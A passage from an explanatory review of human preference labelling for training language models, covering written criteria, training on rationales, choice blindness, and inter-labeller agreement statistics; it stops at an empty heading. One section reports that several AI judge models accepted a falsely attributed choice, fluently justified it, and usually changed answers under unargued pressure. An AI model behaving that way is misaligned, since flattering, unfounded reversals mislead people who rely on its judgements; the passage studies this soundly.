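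Labellers may also be influenced by things they don't mention. In this dataset, they preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that the response people read last made a stronger impression. None of the 24 questions covered order, so the analysis would have missed its influence even if a labeller had mentioned it. The justifications are good evidence of what labellers thought they should cite. To find out what influenced their choices, a researcher would have to change one feature of a response, such as its position or tone, and see whether the choices changed.

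### Asking the public for criteria

Another approach is to ask people directly what a good response should do. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants read up to 20 prompts on which people's values differ, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their choices, and rated the researchers' criteria for a good response. They could also add their own criteria.

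The company compared these views with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The researchers then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the remaining disagreement. In one method, a model read the rankings and justifications, proposed changes, and tested whether those changes brought the Spec-based rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the justifications supported those changes.

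The researcher sometimes noticed things the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, they inferred that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But both methods turn a reason for preferring one response into a general rule, and people can support the reason without accepting the rule. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

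Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the criteria from this study into a public dataset in *CoVal*. After ranking the responses to a prompt, each participant saw six criteria and rated each from −10 to 10. Positive ratings marked things a response should do, negative ratings marked things it should avoid, and ratings further from zero meant the participant cared more. On basic income, participants wanted evidence from real trials and objected to any hint that poorer people are lazy. Only the participant who wrote in a criterion rated it, because the others never saw it.

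Many of the written-in criteria were unusable. The researchers used language models to remove entries that weren't criteria ("+1", "I like this"), contradicted themselves ("be neutral and take a position on one side"), made no sense, or had little to do with the prompt. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, which they released in two versions:

- **CoVal-full** keeps all the usable criteria, about 15 per prompt, even where they conflict. For a prompt about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion tells the model to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another tells it to include Islamic context.
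- **CoVal-core** keeps up to four criteria per prompt. Language models and human reviewers reworded the criteria so that all of them were positive, merged duplicates, and selected the highest-rated ones that were compatible. This makes them easier to use but favours the views that dominated among the participants.

A response's score in the full version is

$$S = \frac{1}{S_{\max}} \sum_{k \in M} \bar{w}_k \, n_k^{1/4}$$

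Here $M$ is the set of criteria that the response meets, including any it should have avoided. $\bar{w}_k$ is the average rating of criterion $k$, $n_k$ is the number of people who rated it, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest possible score.

Suppose a prompt has two criteria. Sixteen people rated the first, with an average of 6, and one person wrote in the second and gave it 10. The first criterion contributes 6 times the fourth root of 16, or 12 points, and the second contributes 10. A response that meets only the first scores 12 out of 22, or 0.55. The fourth root keeps widely rated criteria from dominating the score, but here it also gives one person nearly as much influence as 16 people with milder views. In the simpler core version, a response that meets three of four criteria scores 0.75.

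To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the project, to rank responses to 140 of the prompts. Each person saw three responses per prompt: the original favourite, a rewrite guided by the criteria, and a rewrite aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. In individual comparisons, people preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result was similar for new and returning participants.

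The scores matched the group's average ranking for a prompt better than they matched individual members' rankings. The full scores put 75% of pairs in the same order as the average ranking, and the core scores 76%. This makes sense because the scores come from average ratings and can't reflect what makes one person's taste unusual.

The 75% may, however, partly reflect how the researchers produced the new responses. For the four original responses, the same measure gave only 61% for the full version and 58% for the core, even though the people who ranked those responses had also supplied the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn against a direct comparison because the sets of responses differed. But the original responses had a wider range of scores, which should have made their order easier to predict.

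This is still stronger evidence about what people value than a count of the reasons they mention, because the researchers tested the criteria against new choices. The rewrites are close to an experiment, because if people like a response more after someone rewrites it to meet a criterion, that criterion probably matters to them. However, the 60% figure combines all three pairings, so it doesn't separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of rewriting. The researchers also note that the prepared criteria may have influenced what participants thought of and wrote.

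Written criteria make disagreements easier to examine. One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5-Thinking scored higher than GPT-5-Chat partly because it met a criterion for including the words "I love you no matter what". A critic who thinks a model shouldn't encourage this can delete that criterion and see whether GPT-5-Thinking still scores higher, which wouldn't be possible with a ranking alone.

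### Training on the reasons

One way to use explanations in training is to have a language model learn to write them. The model reads a prompt and two responses, writes a comparison, and names the better response. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to do this with the human-written justifications from HelpSteer2-Preference. They also trained versions that wrote less, and tested them on RewardBench:

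| What the model learned to write | Overall score | Close chat comparisons | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 84.0 | 70.2 | 86.0 |
| The winner only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| One sentence stating the preference | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| The full justification | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |

The human-written reasons lowered the overall score by about two points compared with the label alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can work out for itself why one response is better, perhaps more effectively than by imitating people's explanations. But the reasons raised the score by two points on close chat comparisons, which most resemble the training data. The largest loss was in mathematics and code, where reasons for preferring one chat response to another may not apply.

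Using up to three justifications per task instead of one also raised the overall score, from 86.1 to 88.1. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same choices scored higher, at 91.5. The dataset had fewer than 7,000 training pairs, and labellers received little guidance on how to write their reasons, so a larger or more structured set could give a different result. The models and the benchmark are also old, but the comparison between training methods doesn't depend on how recent they are.

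Machine-written reasons have produced clearer gains, in a different kind of training. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, told a language model which response had won and asked it to explain why. They then added the explanation to DPO, the method that trains a language model directly on pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_j) - \gamma \log \pi(e \mid x, y_c \succ y_j)$$

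The left-hand part is the ordinary DPO loss, where $r_c$ and $r_j$ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. In the added part, $e$ is the explanation, $x$ is the prompt, and $y_c \succ y_j$ means that the chosen response beat the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the explanation. The loss falls as that probability rises, so the model learns to explain why the better response is better, as well as to produce it. $\gamma$ sets the weight of the added part, and when it is zero the formula is ordinary DPO.

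On one dataset, plain DPO needed 9,000 pairs to produce a model that beat its starting point about 60% of the time. With explanations, 3,000 pairs were enough, and further training raised the win rate above 66%. In direct comparisons, the model trained with explanations beat the one trained without them more than 60% of the time on both datasets. Its responses were also more than four fifths shorter on one dataset and over a third shorter on the other, and it did slightly better on a test of factual questions.

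The content of the explanations mattered. When Just and colleagues shuffled them so that each one described the wrong pair, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the correct explanations. When they instead reversed the meaning of each explanation, the resulting model won 10%. Models learned faster from general explanations, which mentioned qualities such as clarity and directness, than from detailed ones, perhaps because the same qualities recur across many prompts.

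These gains don't show that the explanations gave the real reasons for anyone's choice. The model that wrote them was given only the prompt, the responses and the winner, not the judge's reasons. In one of the two datasets, UltraFeedback, the judge wasn't a person. The explanations probably helped by pointing out differences between the responses that a model would otherwise have needed more examples to find. Another language model, GPT-4o, evaluated the results, and the trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether people would notice the same improvement in a large current model.

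These two studies also don't show that machines write better reasons than people. Wang and colleagues trained a judge, while Just and colleagues trained models to write responses, and the studies used different data and models of very different sizes. A fair test would train the same model on the same pairs, once with human explanations and once with machine-written ones.

Sarumi and colleagues report a much larger gain from human-written explanations, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their earlier system predicted each labeller's answers with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses) of 70.5 out of 100. Two systems that also learned to write the labellers' explanations scored 92.3 and 93.9. However, one had the correct labels in its training prompts, and in the other, the part that predicts labels stayed fixed while the part that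 writes explanations was trained. The explanations alone therefore seem unlikely to explain the gain. The test set also had only 50 sentence pairs.

### Do reasons report causes?

People can give sincere reasons for a choice that have little to do with why they made it. Wu (2026) tested this with preference labels in *Aligning to Illusions*, drawing on two older psychology experiments.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described asking people to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position. Instead, they cited differences they thought they saw in the stockings. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the processes behind their judgements, so they offer reasons that seem plausible. Labellers with written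 guidelines could take such reasons from the guidelines.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to give the person the other photograph instead. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. When they didn't notice, they often gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

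Wu adapted the method to chatbot responses with 50 people from Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. Each person read 20 prompts, each with two responses, and picked the better response. On half of the trials, a new page then showed one response under a heading that described it as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. On four of these trials, the page showed the response they had rejected.

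The participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unchallenged. For a prompt about why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant chose a response that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information" and cited a detail that the chosen response lacked.

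Most of the 91% didn't go this far. Wu sorted the explanations by which response they described:

| What the explanation referred to | Number out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 |
| The response that the participant had chosen | 69 |
| The rejected response shown on the page | 42 |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 |

Only 42 explanations, or about one in five, clearly justified the response that the participant had turned down. Another 69 described the original choice, which suggests that many people remembered what they had liked and didn't check the page. This is careless reading, but it doesn't make their reasons false. The remaining 71 were vague, such as "Good response. I like it", and could apply to any choice.

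Eleven participants objected to at least one swap while working. Another nine never objected but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so silence doesn't prove that a person noticed nothing. Some may have assumed that the website had made a mistake, or not thought it worth mentioning. Either way, a developer reading the explanations would see no objection. The explanations that followed unnoticed swaps were similar in length and timing to genuine ones, so checking length or timing wouldn't have separated them.

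Several features of the experiment make 91% a poor estimate for professional labelling:

- **The sample was small.** Fifty people from one recruitment site produced all 200 swaps. Specialists who work for months under written guidelines may pay closer attention.
- **The responses were short and weak.** They came from Anthropic's 2022 data and had at most 500 characters. Participants agreed with the original labels only 56.1% of the time, so many probably had no strong preference to defend.
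- **Only one response was visible.** The justification page removed the other response and the letters A and B, so participants had to rely on memory. Many professional tools keep both responses on the screen.
- **Language models sorted the explanations.** Wu checked the results by hand, but deciding which response a short comment describes can be difficult.

The swap is also artificial. Wu simulates reversed labels in training, but labelling software doesn't normally reverse people's choices secretly. The experiment is more useful as a test of explanations, because it shows that a person can write a fluent and specific reason for a choice they didn't make. Fluency and detail therefore don't prove that a stated reason caused the choice. The experiment doesn't show how often the reasons people give for ordinary choices are wrong. Someone who says they prefer B because A confuses phases with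 eclipses may be giving their real reason.

### Swapping an AI judge's choice

Using a language model as the judge does not reliably avoid the problem. Wu asked fifteen models to choose one response from each of 200 pairs and explain why. The next message referred to the opposite choice as if the model had made it, and asked for more detail. Nine models corrected the mistake at least 98.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 first called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". After being told that it had preferred A, it praised that response as focused and clear.

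This task was easier for the models than for people, because each model's first answer and both responses were still in the text it was processing. In another version, the models first gave only their choice, without reasons. Four models then accepted the false choice significantly more often, while six remained almost perfect. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

Open pressure had a much stronger effect. When the message correctly named the model's choice but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider, the typical model changed its answer 91.4% of the time. This figure covers the thirteen models that received the correct version of the message. Some models may have reasonably reconsidered a close pair, but the message contained no argument. A model's reason is therefore no safer as evidence of what caused its choice, because the model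 can give an equally fluent reason for the opposite choice. The experiment used models older than today's leading ones, and newer models may resist pressure better.

### Does having to explain change the choice?

Having to explain a choice can also affect what people prefer. Wu cites later choice-blindness research in which researchers told people that they had preferred a face they had not chosen. People explained why they preferred it, and then came to prefer it when they chose between the same faces again.

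Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, found that giving reasons can also make judgements worse by an outside standard. They asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained experts had already ranked. The correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 for students who only tasted and rated the jams, and 0.11 for those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, even if these have little to do with their first reaction, and then adjust their opinion to fit. The experiment shows that asking for reasons can change people's ratings, though agreement with experts isn't the only standard for judging them.

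Asking people to justify a judgement can instead make it more reliable when the evidence is on the page. For *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search, and to copy out the passage that supported their judgement. The workers' judgements became more reliable, and experienced workers took almost no extra time. A worker has to read the page to find a passage, and a reviewer can then check whether the passage is relevant.

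Neither experiment involved comparing chatbot responses, but they suggest where explanations are likely to help. A labeller who has to quote the false sentence in the Moon example is more likely to notice that it is false. A labeller who has to say why one poem is more moving than another may choose the poem that is easier to talk about. A developer could test this by asking a random half of the labellers to give reasons before they choose, and the other half only to choose. For factual prompts, the developer could include responses with known errors and see which group chose better. Poems have no answer key, but the developer could still see whether giving reasons changed which poem people preferred.

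## Measuring agreement between labellers

Most prompts have no answer key, so developers usually check preference labels against other preference labels. They give the same pair of responses to two or more people and count how often the choices match. What counts as a good agreement rate depends on how many options the form offered, how close the responses were in quality, and which labels the developer discarded before counting.

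### Percentage agreement and kappa

Suppose two labellers each choose between Response A and Response B for the same 100 pairs:

| | Second labeller chooses A | Second labeller chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller chooses A | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| First labeller chooses B | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They make the same choice on 40 + 35 = 75 pairs, so their percentage agreement is 75%. But two people clicking at random would also match on about half the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for these lucky matches:

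$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement. $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each labeller kept the same overall share of As and Bs but spread them over the pairs at random. The first labeller chooses A 55% of the time and the second 50%, so by chance both would choose A on 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5% of pairs and B on 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5%. That makes $p_e$ 0.5, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.75 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.5$$

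The labellers are halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A negative kappa means that they matched less often than chance would predict.

If the form shuffles the order of the responses, labellers should choose A and B about half the time each. Chance agreement is then close to 50%, and kappa is roughly twice the proportion of agreement, minus one. Agreement of 73% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46, and 63% to about 0.26. Results from *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, fit this rule. Two of its labellers chose the same response 61.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21, and another two did so 49.1% of the time, with a kappa of −0.02.

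Labellers agree by chance less often when they have more options. Dsouza and Kovatchev let labellers say that neither response was better. The shares of the three answers (43%, 37% and 20%) imply chance agreement of about 36%, so their labellers' actual agreement of 59% gives a kappa of about 0.36. On a two-way choice with 50% chance agreement, the same 59% would give a kappa of only 0.18. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four texts, where chance agreement is 25%. The researchers and labellers agreed on 44% of items in a sentiment task and 38% in a summary task, so kappa was only about 0.25 and 0.17.

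Kappa can also mislead when nearly every item gets the same answer. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should apply a user's stated preferences, two people checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0 because anyone who accepts everything would match the other person that often by chance. Both may well have been right, but the data can't show whether they would agree on a bad item. This problem is rare when labellers compare responses shown in shuffled order, but it often affects questions such as "Is this response harmful?", because most responses are harmless.

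### Graded labels and larger groups

Plain kappa counts "slightly better" against "much better" as a complete mismatch. Weighted kappa makes the penalty depend on the distance between the two grades, usually squared:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of items to which the first labeller gave grade $i$ and the second gave grade $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. On a five-point rating scale, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 1 and 2.

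For graded comparisons, weighted kappa mixes disagreement about which response is better with disagreement about how much better it is. On a scale from −2 (A is much better) to +2 (B is much better), two labellers who slightly prefer opposite responses (−1 and +1) are two steps apart, and so are a labeller who sees no difference (0) and one who strongly prefers B (+2). Weighted kappa penalises both disagreements equally, although only the first pair chose opposite winners.

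Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement in the data, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha estimates chance agreement from everyone's labels pooled together, rather than from how often each labeller chooses each option. In the example above, the two labellers chose A 105 times and B 95 times in total. Two labels drawn at random from those 200 would differ 50.1% of the time. The labellers actually disagreed on 25% of items, so alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.501, or 0.50. This is almost the same as kappa, but alpha also works when more than two people judge an item or when different people judge different items.

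| Statistic | Suitable labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any | Rises through luck when there are few options |
| Cohen's kappa | Two labellers, unordered options | Falls towards 0 when one answer dominates |
| Weighted kappa | Two labellers, ordered grades | Mixes the winner with the strength |
| Fleiss' kappa | Several labellers, unordered options | Ignores how far apart the answers are |
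| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of labellers, ordered or unordered, with gaps | Depends on how the researcher measures distance |

Developers don't always follow this table. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier dataset in the same series as HelpSteer3-Preference, used weighted kappa for its roughly 1,000 labellers. The stated reason was that few of them had labelled the same items. That is an odd reason to avoid alpha, which can handle such data, though the two statistics would probably have given similar values.

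The same dataset shows how a dominant answer can lower weighted kappa. Responses averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, and labellers' kappa for coherence was only 0.43 in the final data, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness. The labellers may have judged coherence less carefully, but with so little variation in coherence between responses, even small disagreements would lower kappa.

Researchers often describe these numbers in words. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) calls an alpha of 0.25 "fair", and *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) calls 0.585 "decent". The second figure comes from labels on research papers, not preferences, and people matched 79.2% of the time. These words are conventions and don't establish whether labels are good enough to train on.

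### What agreement implies about accuracy

With two assumptions, agreement between labellers reveals how accurate they are. Every pair must have a right answer, and the labellers' errors must be independent. If each labeller is right with probability $p$, two labellers match when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement $a$ is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

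Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time in their main evaluations, which implies that each was right about 84% of the time. The 2-point margin of error on that agreement puts accuracy between 82% and 85%. Bai and colleagues reported 63% agreement with their crowdworkers, according to de Langis and colleagues. That implies an accuracy of about 75% if researchers and crowdworkers are equally accurate.

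The equation has a second solution, with a minus sign in front of the square root, in which labellers are right 16% of the time and still agree 73% of the time. Choosing 84% assumes that labellers are right more often than wrong.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because some pairs are harder for everyone. Suppose all labellers get the same easy half of the pairs right and guess on the rest. Two labellers will then agree on all the easy pairs and about half the hard ones, or 75% overall. For that level of agreement, the formula gives an accuracy of 85%, but the labellers are right only 75% of the time. Difficulty did vary in Stiennon and colleagues' data, where agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

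Some evidence supports the formula. When the researchers took the majority of three labels, agreement with their own choices rose from 72% to 77%. It would have risen to 78% if the labellers' errors were independent, and not at all if they had been guessing on the hard pairs. Their mistakes therefore seem to have been partly independent. But this check can't reveal a mistake that the researchers shared with the labellers.

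The assumption of a right answer fails more clearly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied pairs of responses on which labellers disagreed. In one example, the prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal taste. If half of all labellers prefer detail and half prefer brevity, two randomly chosen labellers will agree half the time. The formula then gives 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, even though each labeller may have reported their own preference perfectly.

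Discussion can raise agreement without revealing why labellers disagreed. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other 73% of the time when they worked separately, but about 95% of the time when they discussed the comparisons. They may have pointed out errors that others had missed, or given way to each other on questions of taste. Either way, labels from people who have discussed a comparison are not independent.

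### Published agreement figures

When people choose between two responses, published agreement rates are mostly between 60% and 80%. The table gives rates for several well-known early projects and more recent datasets. For *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data by machine, three doctoral students compared 300 pairs of responses in Chinese. MultiPref is a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs, in which four people judged each pair. Its figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who obtained the individual labels.

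| Source | Who compared what | Agreement | Selection reported with the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries: labellers with researchers | 77% | Left out indifferent answers |
| | Summaries: researchers with each other | 73% | Left out indifferent answers |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Responses to users' prompts: labellers who supplied training data | 72.6% | Screened labellers |
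| | The same task: a separate group | 77.3% | No screening test |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Conversations: researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | None |
| MultiPref, from Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Graded comparisons with ties | Weighted kappa 0.268 | None |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 | Students comparing chatbot responses, with ties | 59%, weighted kappa 0.40 | None |
| *TaP*, 2025 | Doctoral students, with ties | Close to 80% | None |
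| HelpSteer3-Preference, from Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Graded comparisons, many by specialists | Weighted kappa 0.890 | Removed outlying labels and contested pairs |
| de Langis and colleagues, 2025 | Three crowdworkers per pair, 1,000 pairs | Alpha 0.25 | Dropped the 1.9% of trials with too little reading |
| *AttuneBench*, 2026 | Three people judging emotional conversations | 49.1% to 62.6%, kappa −0.02 to 0.23 | None |

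These figures don't show which labellers were better. Ouyang and colleagues' unscreened labellers agreed with each other more than those who had passed a test, but the two groups may have judged different responses. People who rely on the same simple cue can also agree more than people who think about the substance. The three students in *TaP* may have agreed partly because they had similar backgrounds.

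Ties also affect measured agreement. About 26% of MultiPref's labels are ties once the longest texts are excluded, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the dataset to train reward models. If one labeller marks a tie and another a slight preference, that counts as a disagreement there, whereas Stiennon and colleagues dropped such pairs before calculating agreement.

The question labellers are asked can change their agreement rate by several percentage points. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. When asked for a single preference, two people can see the same strengths and dangers in a response but weigh them differently. For *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, students agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness.

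Agreement also varies with the type of prompt. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, compares each labeller with the others who judged the same pair. Average agreement was 67.0%, but it ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. It varied this much even though every labeller had to get at least nine of ten easy pairs right to take part. A developer could raise the overall figure by including more of the tasks on which people tend to agree.

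### What filtering does to kappa

HelpSteer3-Preference's kappa of 0.890 is by far the highest in the table, and within the dataset it ranges from 0.857 for prompts in various languages to 0.897 for code. But the researchers calculated kappa after keeping only the three labels closest to each other for every pair and removing pairs on which even those three differed widely.

Suppose five people flip coins to choose between A and B for each of 1,000 pairs. At least three coins must land the same way each time, so a developer who keeps the three most similar labels will always have three identical ones. Agreement is then 100%, with a kappa of about 1, even though the choices were random. Real labellers don't flip coins, and six grades leave more room for disagreement than two options, but part of any kappa calculated this way still comes from the selection.

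Two earlier datasets in the series give figures from before and after filtering:

| Labels counted | HelpSteer2, ratings for helpfulness | HelpSteer2-Preference, graded comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| As first collected | 0.465 | 0.489 |
| After clearer guidance, quality checks and keeping the three closest labels | 0.706 | |
| After also removing contested items | 0.791 | 0.843 |
| After also removing pairs that average zero | | 0.878 |

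Some of HelpSteer2's improvement in agreement probably came from better judgement. Wang and colleagues clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, and people who understand a task better should agree more. But the researchers also removed labellers who often disagreed with others, and their filtering excluded about half of all the labels. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from removing disagreement instead.

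In HelpSteer2-Preference, filtering alone raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. The filter removed outlying labels, then removed any pair of responses whose remaining labels were still too far apart. For example, if a pair was labelled −3, −1, 2 and 3, the filter removed the −3, then removed the whole pair because −1 and 3 differ by four points. A pair labelled −1, −1 and 1 passed the filter, but its average rounds to zero. Removing all pairs whose average rounded to zero brought kappa to 0.878. HelpSteer3-Preference kept such pairs, so its kappa of 0.890 is best compared with 0.843. However, its table lists 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, next to a pair count that includes the pairs that rounded to zero.

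Wang and colleagues attribute HelpSteer3-Preference's high kappa to recruitment and quality control as well as filtering, but they don't report the kappa before filtering. The closest available estimate is the earlier dataset's 0.489. The figure for HelpSteer3-Preference may have been higher because its labellers were specialists, or lower because its prompts were harder.

Zhang and colleagues put the excluded items back into HelpSteer2, treated differences between ratings as preferences, and report a weighted kappa of 0.389. This is less than half the published 0.791 for helpfulness, although the published figure measures agreement on the ratings themselves.

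Dsouza and Kovatchev got a similar rise with a simpler rule. They removed the 13% of pairs with the largest disagreements, which raised weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72. The rise is largely a result of removing disagreements, though they take it as support for the data's quality. Each pair had only two labels, so the labels on some of the remaining pairs must have matched by chance, and some of the removed pairs may have had one careless label and one good one.

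Removing contested pairs can be a sensible way to prepare training data, and a kappa calculated after filtering correctly describes how closely the remaining labels agree. But it doesn't predict how often a new labeller would agree with them. A developer could measure that by asking people whose labels weren't used in the filtering to label a sample of the remaining pairs.

### Reliability and validity

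Agreement compares different people's answers to the same item, while self-consistency compares one person's answers to it at different times. A labeller who always chooses the shorter response and another who always chooses the longer one are perfectly self-consistent, but they never agree. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants asked their own questions and judged answers that drew on their personal details. Nobody else could judge those answers in their place, so the researchers had to measure self-consistency instead of agreement.

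Self-consistency also limits how much agreement a developer can expect. By the earlier formula, people would have the 68.0% self-consistency seen in that experiment if they each gave their usual answer 80% of the time and made a mistake the other 20%. Two people with identical tastes and that same error rate would also agree only 68% of the time. The estimate is rough because the sample was small and some people may have changed their minds.

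Both measures concern reliability, which is whether a judgement comes out the same when someone repeats it. Neither measures validity, which is whether the judgement captures what the developer wanted to know. Suppose a developer collects 100 science prompts like the one about the Moon, each with a polished wrong response and a clumsy correct one, and asks labellers to choose the more accurate response. The order of the responses is shuffled, but no labeller knows the science, and all of them choose the polished response every time. Agreement is then 100%, kappa is 1 and self-consistency is perfect, even though every label is wrong.

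Adding more labellers of the same kind would make these labels look even more certain. If one astronomer joined the group, a filter that keeps the three closest labels would discard the astronomer's label as an outlier, even though it was the only correct one.

To detect errors that all labellers share, a developer has to compare the labels with something other than more labels. For summaries, *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) suggests testing whether longer summaries get higher ratings and looking for the longest stretches of text that a summary shares with its source. The second check would have exposed the copying that Ziegler and colleagues' labellers rewarded. A link between length and ratings is harder to interpret, because a longer summary may be better.

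Agreement between labellers doesn't show that they read the responses. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text so that labellers had to move the mouse over words to read them. Labellers tended to skip words near the end of a response, especially one they rejected. Those who agreed with each other lingered on 58% of the words on average, and those who disagreed lingered on 57%, which was not a significant difference. People rarely linger on short words such as "a", so neither figure should be near 100%. But if a response's only false statement is in its last sentence, two labellers can both stop reading before they reach it and still give the same label.

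## Careless and biased judgements

A label can differ from the intended judgement because of random error, which favours no particular kind of response, or systematic bias, which favours some feature of a response, such as its length, regardless of quality.

Suppose each of 100 pairs has a right answer, and the longer response is better in half of them. A tired labeller judges 80 pairs properly and clicks at random on the other 20, getting about half of those wrong. An attentive labeller who likes long answers gets the 80 clear pairs right but picks the longer response in the 20 close ones, and also gets about half of those wrong.

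| | Tired labeller | Labeller who likes length |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels out of 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong labels that favour the longer response | 5 | 10 |
| Agreement between two such labellers | 82% | 100% |
| Wrong labels after a majority vote of five such labellers | About 1 | 10 |

Suppose two groups of labellers judge the same 100 pairs of responses, and each labeller gets 90 right. The labellers in the first group are tired and make mistakes on different pairs, so a majority vote corrects nearly all of them. Those in the second group all favour longer responses and get the same ten pairs wrong, so adding more votes from labellers with that bias won't help. Because the second group also agrees perfectly, an agreement check would make it look like the better one.

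The two kinds of error change the Bradley–Terry formula differently. If a labeller guesses with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of preferring A becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, an 88% chance falls to 80%, but an even pair stays even. If A is the longer response and the labeller has a bias $b$ towards length, the chance is

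$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B + b)$$

When $b$ is 1, the longer of two equally good responses wins 73% of the time, and a longer response that is a full point worse still wins half the time.

### Inattention, fatigue and misread instructions

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, checked whether crowdworkers were paying attention by including responses that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rated these below the genuine response beside them more than 97% of the time. If a guess is right half the time, at most about 6% of the judgements were guesses. But raters can spot an answer to the wrong question at a glance. Crowdworkers in the same project overlooked factual errors, which take longer to check, so someone can pass this kind of test without reading carefully.

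Researchers often guard against fatigue without measuring it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes an experiment in which 165 crowdworkers each classified at most 20 texts, a limit meant to reduce fatigue. Language models' labels still matched those of other human coders better than the crowdworkers' labels did. Long sessions are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though the experiment can't show how much worse people get after several hours.

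Fatigue may increase systematic bias as well as random error. Hosking and colleagues expect labellers to look for shortcuts and to judge fluency, which is easy to see, instead of facts, which are harder to check. A developer who tests for fatigue only by looking for erratic choices would miss a labeller who becomes more consistent late in the day by always picking the response that looks more thorough.

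Misreading instructions can do more damage than guessing. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful response in one task and the more harmful one in another. Someone who forgot which task they were doing would reverse their labels, so ten labels would contain ten mistakes instead of the five or so expected from guessing. If only a few people misread an instruction, others can outvote them, but if most people misread it in the same way, the labels will be systematically biased.

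### What labellers say about time and pay

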